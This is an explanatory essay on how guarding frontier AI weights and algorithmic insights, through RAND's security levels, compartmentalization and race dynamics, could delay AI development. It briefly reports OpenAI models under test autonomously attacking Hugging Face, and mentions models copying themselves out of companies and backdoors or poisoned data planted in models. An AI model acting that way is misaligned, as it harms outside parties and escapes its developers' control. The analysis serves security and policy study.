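# Security, secrecy and state control as causes of delay in advanced AI

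## What security overhead is and how it could delay AI

Security overhead is the time, money, computing power and staff effort that protecting an AI system takes away from building or releasing it. The term matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train these models on large clusters of specialized chips, use them internally, and then sell access to them. Protection can cause delays at each of these stages. An engineer who waits for permission to open a file works more slowly. A company that pauses a training run until its network is secure finishes that run later. A government that bars foreign customers from a model delays access only for those customers.

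### What developers guard, and against whom

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because whoever copies them has the model. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led work on the subject at the American research institute RAND, said weights are attractive because they are the end product of everything costly in AI, including computing power, training data and refined methods. He cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now, and said that costs were climbing fast.

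Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They range from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to tricks for cleaning data or running a finished model faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. A stolen method can therefore make up for a shortage of chips. It can also improve every model the thief trains afterwards, although it does not provide a working model immediately, as stolen weights do.

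Insights are also harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. They are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. RAND's main answer is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge and access so that each person sees only what they need for their work.

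Both assets are stored on computing clusters, and the clusters that train models are not the only ones that need protecting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a model's weights are also on the machines that run it for customers and staff. He expected those machines to far outnumber the training machines and to be less well protected.

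RAND grades attackers by the resources behind an operation. The lowest grade is a single person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000. The highest is the equivalent of 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a leading state. RAND's security levels for weights (SL1 to SL5) and for insights (ISL1 to ISL5) match these grades. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of RAND's 2024 study of weights by a co-author's security firm, counts 38 ways for attackers to get in, and the 2026 study of insights counts 44.

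Quite a few of the alleged breaches are mundane. An indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes alleges that a Google engineer pasted source code into Apple Notes, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The following month, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that AI companies were recruiting former intelligence staff to counter foreign spies.

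Rival firms can extract a model's capabilities without a break-in through distillation, in which a developer collects another model's answers on a large scale and trains its own model on them. Three US security agencies said in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of accused firms at six and lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

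Some dangers involve no theft. A paying customer may use a model to break into a bank or plan a biological attack. The model may also do something that nobody authorized. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### How guarding turns into delay

The claim that security slows AI depends on four steps, any of which can fail. A model becomes more valuable or more dangerous, so its owner or a government guards it more closely. The added security makes the work harder, and that delays something.

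Opinion on the first step changed quickly. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 series, Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading American laboratories treated security as "an afterthought", although they believed they were building the most powerful weapon their country had ever had. He called for data centers cut off from outside networks, intense vetting of staff, and government help with both. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he said, had disrupted cybersecurity around the world. Both men were arguing for policies, and Amodei's company sells the product whose importance he describes. Their statements are good evidence of how insiders had come to regard AI, but they tell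 us little about how much overhead guarding it adds.

Aschenbrenner addressed the objection that security slows AI development. His example, which is not based on measurement, is security that slows each American laboratory by 10%. No company would want to accept that slowdown alone, since its competitors would pull ahead. But he argued that the country would do better to progress at 90% of full speed and keep its lead than to progress at full speed and have every discovery stolen. This comparison assumes that weak security gives away everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a reason to doubt that, since a stolen training recipe helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Large Chinese developers have at least some of all three, so this point weakens his argument but doesn't refute it.

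AI companies do not always tighten security as their models become more dangerous. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only moderately raised security for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, because still higher levels are probably not worth their "costs to innovation". A company that reasons this way avoids the delay but accepts the risk. Governments have intervened in other industries for a similar reason. A RAND review of security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that the bodies behind those rules did not trust market forces alone to produce adequate safeguards.

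Security measures can slow AI development in several ways. A researcher who isn't allowed to see other teams' work may spend a week on a problem that another team solved last month. Monitoring software uses chips that could otherwise train models. Security work also takes staff from other projects, and whatever they would have built is part of the overhead. One unnamed source told The Indian Express that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden from basic precautions but a considerable one from measures strong enough to stop a capable state. Such measures tend to restrict collaboration and slow development.

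Security friction causes delay only where other work has to wait for it. If a training run can't start until new chips arrive, an engineer's lost afternoon may not change the start date. If the run can't start until the network is secure, each day lost in securing it delays the run. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the second situation, citing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

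The delay also depends on how long the friction lasts. A one-off halt moves every later date back by the same amount, while a lasting slowdown adds more delay for as long as it continues. Suppose a project would reach one milestone in 18 months and another in 36. A single two-month halt would move these to 20 and 38 months. Working at 90% of the old speed, Aschenbrenner's figure, would move them to 20 and 40. The first milestone's date alone would not show which had happened.

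### Four things that can be late

Security and control measures can delay the training of the next model or a model's internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of it inside the company, including for AI research. They can also delay a model's general release to all customers or its spread to users in other countries. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its safety framework, it warned that the measures might have two separate effects, slowing innovation and reducing broad access to capabilities.

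The current version of Google's framework shows how separate the four can be. It has one set of conditions for weight security and another for deployment mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for abuse. If a model becomes able to help seriously with a biological attack, Google wants adequate deployment mitigations before any external deployment, but says internal deployment and further development need not wait for them. If a model could speed up AI research itself, high-risk internal uses must wait as well, though further development still need not. The condition on weight security has no such exemption. Google must either reach the recommended level or judge its existing protection adequate, for instance because competitors with similar models have no better security.

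Under these rules, a missing safeguard against misuse delays customers' access but not research, while one against theft could in principle stop both. How often that happens depends on how readily Google judges its existing protection against theft to be adequate, and the wording of the rules gives Google wide discretion.

A company can therefore release a model late without slowing its internal progress, and may use the withheld model to build its successor. Amodei says that models now write most of the code at major AI companies, so a company that locks its own researchers out of a new model also slows the training of the next one. Delaying general release affects development more slowly, through lost revenue and lost experience with real users. Conversely, when a company halts a training run, customers keep using the models already on sale and may not notice for months.

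In a restricted release, a developer makes a model, or some of its abilities, available only to selected users, so a bank's security team might get the model on time while a student has to wait. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries, which would slow foreign developers without affecting an American training run. He also wants governments to have the power to block a dangerous model's deployment, but his proposals do not include a power to stop its training. Government orders in June 2026 already concerned who may use a model.

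### Motives, and which of them count as security

Developers and governments hold models back for at least five reasons, and only some of these produce security overhead in the strict sense.

| Motive | Typical measures | Security overhead in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or insights | Access controls, vetting of staff, isolated clusters | Yes |
| Unauthorized actions by the model | Sealed test environments, monitoring of what the model does | Yes for containment; no for training the model to behave |
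| Commercial secrecy | Need-to-know rules, unpublished methods | Yes for the work of guarding; no for the decision to stay silent |
| Misuse by customers | Refusals, identity checks, restricted release | No |
| State control | Approval before release, limits on foreign users | No, unless the state orders protection against theft |

The last column follows from the definition. A cost counts as security overhead if it comes from keeping weights, insights or clusters out of unauthorized hands. The cost of safeguards against misuse doesn't count, because they protect the public from what a model can do for its authorized users. Company policies make the same distinction. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists weight security and deployment mitigations as separate elements, with weight security in 11 policies and deployment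 mitigations in 12. Containment is less clear. Google places the risk that a model copies itself out of the company under security, and barriers that keep a model in also keep thieves out, so it makes sense to count those barriers as security overhead.

Commercial secrecy overlaps almost completely with protection against theft, because the same measures protect a company's profits and a country's lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the protection of insights as both a commercial and a national-security matter. Security overhead does not include a company's choice to keep a method or a finished model to itself for advantage. That choice may slow other developers a great deal while taking the company hardly any effort.

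Real cases seldom have a single motive. Companies defend against distillation, a form of copying, by monitoring and excluding customers, which from outside looks just like a precaution against misuse. Astra, the model that OpenAI announced for release in September 2026, is even harder to classify. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) connected the restricted release with both the growing potential for misuse and the July attack on Hugging Face, in which the models acted on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a model with such hacking ability needs stronger safeguards "during development and before release", so the same finding about Astra affected two of the four dates.

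The isolation of Astra's research environment counts as security overhead, but the limits on ordinary customers' access to its hacking tools do not. Other delays can't be classified this way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or unauthorized behavior and may slow or stop it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. A customer affected by such a false alarm can't tell whether suspected cyber misuse or suspected unauthorized behavior triggered it.

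## What theory predicts about secrecy, security and speed

### The arithmetic of delay

Take first a security measure that uses up computing power. Suppose it affects a share f of a developer's research computing and makes that part more expensive by a fraction c. A model that used to need one unit of computing now needs 1 + fc units. The developer can still train the model, but it has to wait until its supply of computing has grown enough to cover the difference. If the supply multiplies by g every year, it is g^t times as large after t years, and the wait ends when g^t equals 1 + fc. Solving for t gives:

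delay in years = ln(1 + fc) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If security makes half of the research computing 20% more expensive, fc is 0.10. If the supply also grows fivefold a year, the delay is 0.095 divided by 1.609, or 0.059 years (about 22 days). The delay is this short because the supply grows so fast. If the supply only doubled each year, the same measure would cause a delay of 50 days. At fivefold growth, even doubling the cost of all research computing would cause a delay of only about five months.

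The formula describes a one-off delay, which puts every later milestone back by the same 22 days. Under a lasting slowdown, the delay grows over time. Researchers who work at 90% of their normal speed reach a milestone 24 months away after 26.7 months (24 divided by 0.9), which is 81 days late, and a milestone 48 months away more than five months late. A 10% loss of working time therefore delays the 24-month milestone nearly four times as much as a 10% loss of chips.

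The formula's assumptions often fail. It applies only if computing power is what limits the developer's progress and the overhead stays at the same percentage. A developer that tightens security every year adds to the delay each time, and raising the overhead from 10% to 20% increases the total delay from 22 days to 41. The formula also assumes that security does not slow the growth of computing power, but money spent on guards and shielded buildings could have bought chips. If that spending cut annual growth from a factor of 5 to a factor of 4.5, a milestone 24 months away would arrive after 25.7 months, and later milestones would be delayed by more.

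A more detailed model gives delays of a similar size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows AI developers from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario and does not offer as an estimate. Computing doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research. A developer that halves the share of its computing that goes to research takes 22.1 months, only 4.1 months longer, because it reaches each later stage with more chips than a full-speed developer would have.

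The simple formula gives six months for the same halving. The answers differ because Gan's developer has no handicap before the period begins, so its delay starts at zero and is still growing towards six months when the period ends. For an overhead of 10%, Gan's equation gives about 16 days, and the simple formula at the same growth rate gives 25 days. Gan studies deliberate slowing, but chips lost to security would have the same effect in the equation. The equation holds however strongly AI speeds up AI research, but it leaves out human working time, so it can't be used to estimate how much delay slower researchers would cause.

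### Secrecy and the pace of the whole field

Those calculations concern a single developer, but secrecy also changes what everyone else can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined many of these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he meant the prompt public release of source code, algorithms and scientific insights. Most of his arguments apply in reverse to secrecy.

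In the short run, openness speeds the spread of existing methods, since any number of people can use an algorithm without using it up. Bostrom thought further openness would add little because so much was already public. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Companies that now keep their methods secret have more to release, so their secrecy probably slows the field more than it would have in 2017.

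Over a longer period, secrecy can both slow progress and speed it up. It wastes effort, because researchers at different companies solve the same problem separately. A secretive company may also lose recruits, because talented researchers like to publish and build a reputation. But a company that must give its ideas away can't earn much from them, so it may spend less on finding new ones. Bostrom doubted that investment would collapse without secrecy. Copying takes time, which gives the originator a head start, and companies also do research to keep up the skills they need to use other people's results. He concluded that one company's decision to be more open would probably speed progress, while a rule forcing openness on everybody could speed it or slow it.

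The effect on followers is easier to predict. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. On that estimate, perfect American secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by that much without changing the date of the American one. That delay is far longer than the 22 days in the example above, so secrecy may slow the spread of a technology much more than it slows the leader. Secrecy may also affect how the follower behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

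A secret project may also attract state money. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Spending on that scale could easily speed a project up more than its security rules slow it down. But secrecy would not deserve all the credit, since the United States paid because it feared a German bomb, and secrecy was one of its conditions for paying.

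*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for a state that tries to build superhuman AI before its rivals. Rivals will keep pace if they can steal the results, and may attack the project if they can't. Tight security also makes an attack easier because it concentrates the work in a few places. An attack would cause far more delay than any overhead from security, but the argument depends on a guess about what frightened governments would do.

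Secrecy can also make it easier for a leader to slow down voluntarily. Bostrom imagined a developer who has a working AI but needs six more months to make it reliably controllable. If rivals have the same algorithms and are only weeks behind, stopping for six months means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. If secrecy has kept rivals further behind, the developer can choose to wait without losing its lead.

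Gan, unlike Bostrom, concludes that openness could slow development. In his ideal case every company publishes every finding at once, so nobody can get ahead and nobody gains by hurrying. The companies then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, and the period that took 18 months under competition takes 69. In Bostrom's model, developers can still pull ahead by using more chips or adding one last insight to the shared knowledge. Gan concedes that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. Real openness is therefore closer to Bostrom's version, and there is little reason to expect it to slow anyone down.

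### What rivals know about each other

A company can hide its methods while letting everyone see how good its AI models are, or do the reverse. Several theoretical models deal only with knowledge of rivals' capabilities. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016.

In their model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

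Suppose two teams compete, with µ = 2 and e = 1, so each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take full precautions. A team that cut its precaution from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing overall.

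If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its precaution at half that capability. A team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8, and a team with 1.2 chooses 0.6. Each team's score is its capability minus its precaution, so the stronger team wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team has to beat a rival that might drop all its precautions and score 1.2. It can therefore set its precaution level no higher than 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises to 60%. Against a rival with a capability of 0.3, it could take full precautions and still win. The table gives the risk in these cases and the average over all possible pairs of teams.

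| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.6 and 1.2 | Capabilities 1.6 and 0.3 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 60% | 0% | 42% |

On average, then, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, but the result depends on the parameters. When µ and e are both 0.5, so that the teams are less hostile and skill matters less than cutting corners, the risk is lower when capabilities are public (67%) than when each team knows only its own (78%). Adding a third team to the original example would raise the risk from 0 to 33%, even if no team knew any capability, including its own.

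This model doesn't represent time, but precautions set a team back in the race, so we can naturally interpret them as time spent. On that reading, the winner works slowly and carefully if it knows nothing about its rivals, and hurries if it sees one close behind. Secrecy about capabilities would then slow the leaders by making them feel less pressure to hurry, rather than by adding overhead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model. In their version the team with the higher score doesn't always win, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead counts. In the case they plot, with high enmity, public information is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At m = 6, a team that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one that leads by 0.5 wins 95%. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains a team little, even against a close rival.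 Publicity then helps, because a team that would otherwise fear being behind can see where it stands. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an old one. Frontier AI may now fit that description, in which case secrecy about capabilities would be safer, but they say decisiveness is hard to quantify.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical cases in which secrecy had opposite effects on rivals. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles and hid how few it had. The US Air Force expected it to have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, because its rivals did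 not know how far it had got and could relax. AI is well known and widely feared, as the Soviet missile program was, so the missile case is probably the better guide. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and the cases don't test it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that fear of being behind leads to risk-taking. In the experiment, players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They took more risks when they fell behind and fewer when they were ahead, and they tended to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a stylized game, and a company with investors and a safety team may act differently.

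All the models so far let each team choose its precautions only once, but in practice companies watch each other for years and can adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if that risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

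In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When internal progress stays hidden until deployment, a firm that breaks the restraint can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds, and a longer lag makes this more tempting. *Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite, that ignorance keeps teams careful. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see, which seems closer to an industry in which companies release several models a year. Their analysis suggests that a company that withholds a model from the public for security reasons, while using it internally, may give its rivals a reason to hurry. It probably understates this effect, because it assumes that a hidden capability earns nothing until deployment, whereas a real company can use a withheld model to build the next one.

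### Whether any firm will pay for strong security alone

Aschenbrenner expected no company to accept a security slowdown alone. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on the safety practices of AI companies, makes the same argument about SL5. Its author thinks that SL5 would be a heavy burden, mainly because it would slow development, so companies don't plan to adopt it, and strong security requires coordination. He says that his impressions come from conversations with security people and that he doesn't know the details of the burden.

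The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a similar case in an essay whose authors devised RAND's security levels. It adds that a company suffers only part of the harm from a breach. For example, a foreign state could plant a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, which would not affect the company's peacetime profits.

This argument is stronger if SL5 slows researchers than if it only uses up computing. Losing 10% of its computing would put a company about three weeks behind, which a leader could bear alone. If SL5 slowed researchers by 10%, the company would be 2.7 months behind after two years and would keep falling further behind. Whether it could survive that depends on how closely its rivals follow. SL5 restricts how people work as well as using chips, so the lasting slowdown is more likely, and in that case the argument is serious.

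Security also benefits the company that adopts it. A company that prevents theft keeps its lead over whoever would have stolen from it, and AI Lab Watch acknowledges that a very secure company might become the government's favorite supplier. Companies also sometimes accept delay without waiting for their competitors to do the same. OpenAI has reported that its security measures add computing overhead, and it paused training in the summer of 2026 without an agreement that bound its competitors. These examples don't show that a company would accept a permanent slowdown alone, and the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI an unusually strong reason to pause.

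Company policies suggest that competition does affect these decisions. AI Lab Watch quotes clauses from the policies then in force at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that let each company relax its safeguards, or not adopt them, if others don't do the same. OpenAI's clause, the strictest, required the company to confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, announce the change, and stay more protective than that rival. These clauses matter more because companies can't see each other's security and have no easy way to prove their own, so each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners.

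In Gan's model, the speed of the whole field depends on coordination, because when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Similarly, a heavy security burden on one company delays that company, but someone else may make the next advance. A rule that binds every company would delay the advance.

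States or companies could also coordinate through a trade. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Secrecy helps make such a pact possible, because the leader can't trade what the laggard has already stolen. But strict secrecy rules might forbid the leader from sharing anything.

IFP proposes avoiding part of the problem by preparing strong security now and switching it on later. It calls this "optionality" and says it "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". Over two to three years, the government would pay for much of the preparation, including tamper-resistant hardware, methods for checking software and better screening of staff. It would also build small pilot data centers that run finished models but don't train new ones, followed by full-scale secure facilities costing tens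 of billions of dollars. AI Lab Watch also favors early preparation, saying that it would probably be prohibitively expensive for a company to reach SL5 in less than about two years.

The claim that preparation causes no delay is a little too strong, because the work needs security engineers, who are scarce, and some of them would have to come from AI companies. Public money can pay for these engineers, but training more would take time. Still, preparing would probably cause much less delay than being unprepared. Suppose that preparation used 10% of a company's computing, which delayed it by 22 days, and that an unprepared company would have to stop for two years once it needed SL5. Preparation would then reduce the expected delay if the chance of needing SL5 were above 3%.

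This calculation assumes that the unprepared company would stop. AI Lab Watch expects companies to abandon their security plans when these become burdensome. A company that carries on with weak protection accepts a higher risk of theft instead of a delay, so preparation would not save it time. Preparation would still be useful if it made strong security practical enough for the company to use.

Preparation also postpones the slowdown from operating at SL5. When it is time to start, every company will again have a reason to let the others go first. IFP leaves open whether governments should then require strong security, reward it or rely on companies to adopt it voluntarily. Unless operating at SL5 has become much less burdensome by then, a voluntary approach would face the same problem that keeps companies from adopting SL5 today.

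## What security experts expect strong protection to cost

The burden of SL5 depends on what it demands of the people who work under it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the SL scale, setting out what a developer would have to do to protect its weights from five grades of attacker. The study draws on interviews with just over thirty experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, national security officials and insider-threat specialists. They scored how feasible each of 38 attacks was for each grade of attacker, though most commented on only a minority of the attacks.

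The attacks range from exploiting outdated software to staging a military takeover. An attacker may also bribe an employee, send a spy to a job interview or work out what a computer is doing from the electromagnetic signals it gives off. A $180 USB cable can give an outsider full remote control of a device. Eight of the attacks are probably beyond criminals and disgruntled employees but within the reach of capable states.

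RAND used these scores to build the security levels. It placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Shielding against leaked signals, for example, first appears at SL4, which should stop most routine operations by leading states. A strong defense against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so each level requires a long list of measures, including all those from the levels below.

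SL1 consists of measures most offices already take, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. At SL2 the company keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, and hires outsiders to test its defenses. At SL3 it assumes that an attacker may already be inside. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. At SL4 the company relies on hardware instead of software at the most critical points, and uses devices that limit how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At SL5 it stores the weights, except for copies in production use, on a network with no outside connection, and supervises everyone who goes near them. It uses only software that it wrote or that comes from an extremely reliable source. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4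 and eight at SL5.

RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. SL5 goes further by putting security ahead of keeping systems running. For example, if an important production system breaks down, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault, and must use the tools already inside even if that prolongs the repair.

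### What was missing in 2024, and what has changed

No company could have reached SL5 in 2024 at any price. RAND judged that existing products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so developers would have to create several of the components first. For example, banks and other companies keep secret keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. RAND recommended building a similar device to run machine learning models, so that a company could serve a model to customers while meeting SL5. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, also wasn't ready for production use, and SL4 already required it.

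Chips have improved since then, but not enough. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial AI chips now offer confidential computing to varying degrees. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected part of the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. The manufacturers' security designs also don't cover physical attacks on the chip, and current designs don't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to commit a theft. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, removes the dependence on the main processor and checks the order of operations, but companies would need large numbers of chips with such protections.

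The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted guidance on AI data centers that analyzes threats and gaps in their security. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that earlier NIST security publications have become part of what regulators expect. If the same happened with this guidance, companies would have less freedom to put off the expense.

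### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

For RAND's second study, on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more sent in answers. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants judged whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could counter it, and the researchers converted these judgments into scores on a five-point scale. They then adjusted the levels at which the defenses seemed too weak or too strong for the attackers, and asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for corrections. The study appeared in July 2026, but the workshop took place more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

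Of the study's 44 attacks, 38 come from the work on model weights, and most of the six new ones are possible because people can see, hear and remember ideas. A spy can watch or listen from outside the building, do the same from inside it, or look over a researcher's shoulder on a train. Someone at a conference can draw an idea out of a researcher in friendly conversation, and former employees can take what they know to their next job. In the sixth attack, an adversary tampers with training data so that a model later reveals its developer's methods.

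Size explains much of the difference between protecting weights and protecting ideas. Weights can fill terabytes, so Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold them. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who had defeated every other defense would still need about 231 days to get a two-terabyte model out. A two-page description of a new training method, at perhaps 10 kilobytes, would take a tenth of a second. The cap hardly interferes with research that sends out only short results, but protecting ideas is more disruptive, because a company has to restrict what its staff say, carry and read.

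The experts worried most about people. Several attacks seemed feasible even for amateurs, since they depend on mistakes such as an exposed password or a badly configured server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that internal AI tools pose a newer danger. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secret to someone on another team who only asked for help with a bug. A company that wants to keep secrets from passing between teams must restrict the assistant too, which could be expensive now that models write much of the code.

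A developer doesn't have to protect weights and insights equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Such a company would accept heavy restrictions around a few systems and leave most conversations unrestricted. The choice also depends on how long an idea stays valuable. Some ideas give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them, and a company that slows its own researchers to protect such an idea could easily lose more time than the idea is worth.

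### Where the burden begins

The main measure for protecting insights is compartmentalization, which becomes stricter at each level above ISL1. The table shows how it changes and how much burden Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect each level as a whole to impose.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the company divides knowledge | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No special division | Minimal |
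| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Encryption and the operating system separate compartments, even from privileged users | Likely to reshape the organization |
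| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works in two of the top compartments, and compartments use separate suppliers | Likely to reshape the organization |

ISL1 and ISL2 are close to what well-run companies do anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many AI developers have already adopted these measures or ought to want them, though they did not inspect any company. Where a developer has already adopted them, the first two levels add almost no further delay.

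At ISL3, a company labels documents by sensitivity, bans personal devices from AI research and monitors staff for unusual behavior. Defense contractors and other regulated companies already work under comparable rules and still deliver products. The same rules may slow AI researchers more, because they often don't know in advance whose results they will need, while a contractor usually works to an agreed specification.

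From ISL4 onwards, the restrictions extend to employees' private lives, with staff required to report certain relationships, submit social media posts for review and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The company also takes on large construction and screening projects. It may need walls that block radio signals, soundproof rooms and hardware replaced on a fixed schedule. Some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 may be impossible without government help.

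### One researcher's day at ISL2 and at ISL5

A researcher might find that her training run has become unstable for no obvious reason. At ISL2, she starts work at home on an encrypted laptop. She can't install a browser extension she wants because it isn't on the company's approved list. She can use an online coding assistant to plot the data, since the rule against such assistants begins only at ISL4. She describes the problem over an encrypted channel to a colleague on another team. He saw the same fault last month and sends her his notes, which her team clearly needs. By the afternoon she is testing a fix, and the only inconveniences from security have been a login check and the missing extension.

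At ISL5 the company forbids remote work on its insights and may even house an employee on site. She leaves her phone outside the shielded building and passes a biometric check. Her computer has no internet connection, and any coding assistant has to run on the company's own machines. A second authorized person must be present before she opens the most sensitive files. Someone has to audit any new software library before she uses it. Guards screen her when she leaves.

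All of this takes time, but not having her colleague's notes may set her back more. He now works in another top compartment, and she doesn't know that he has seen the fault. Information can cross between compartments only under strict rules for physical transfer, and someone would first have to realize that the notes were worth transferring. She may spend weeks repeating his experiment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in two compartments especially difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. They advise companies to organize the work so that few people need access to more than one compartment. That works best when managers can predict which ideas researchers will need to combine, which is often impossible.

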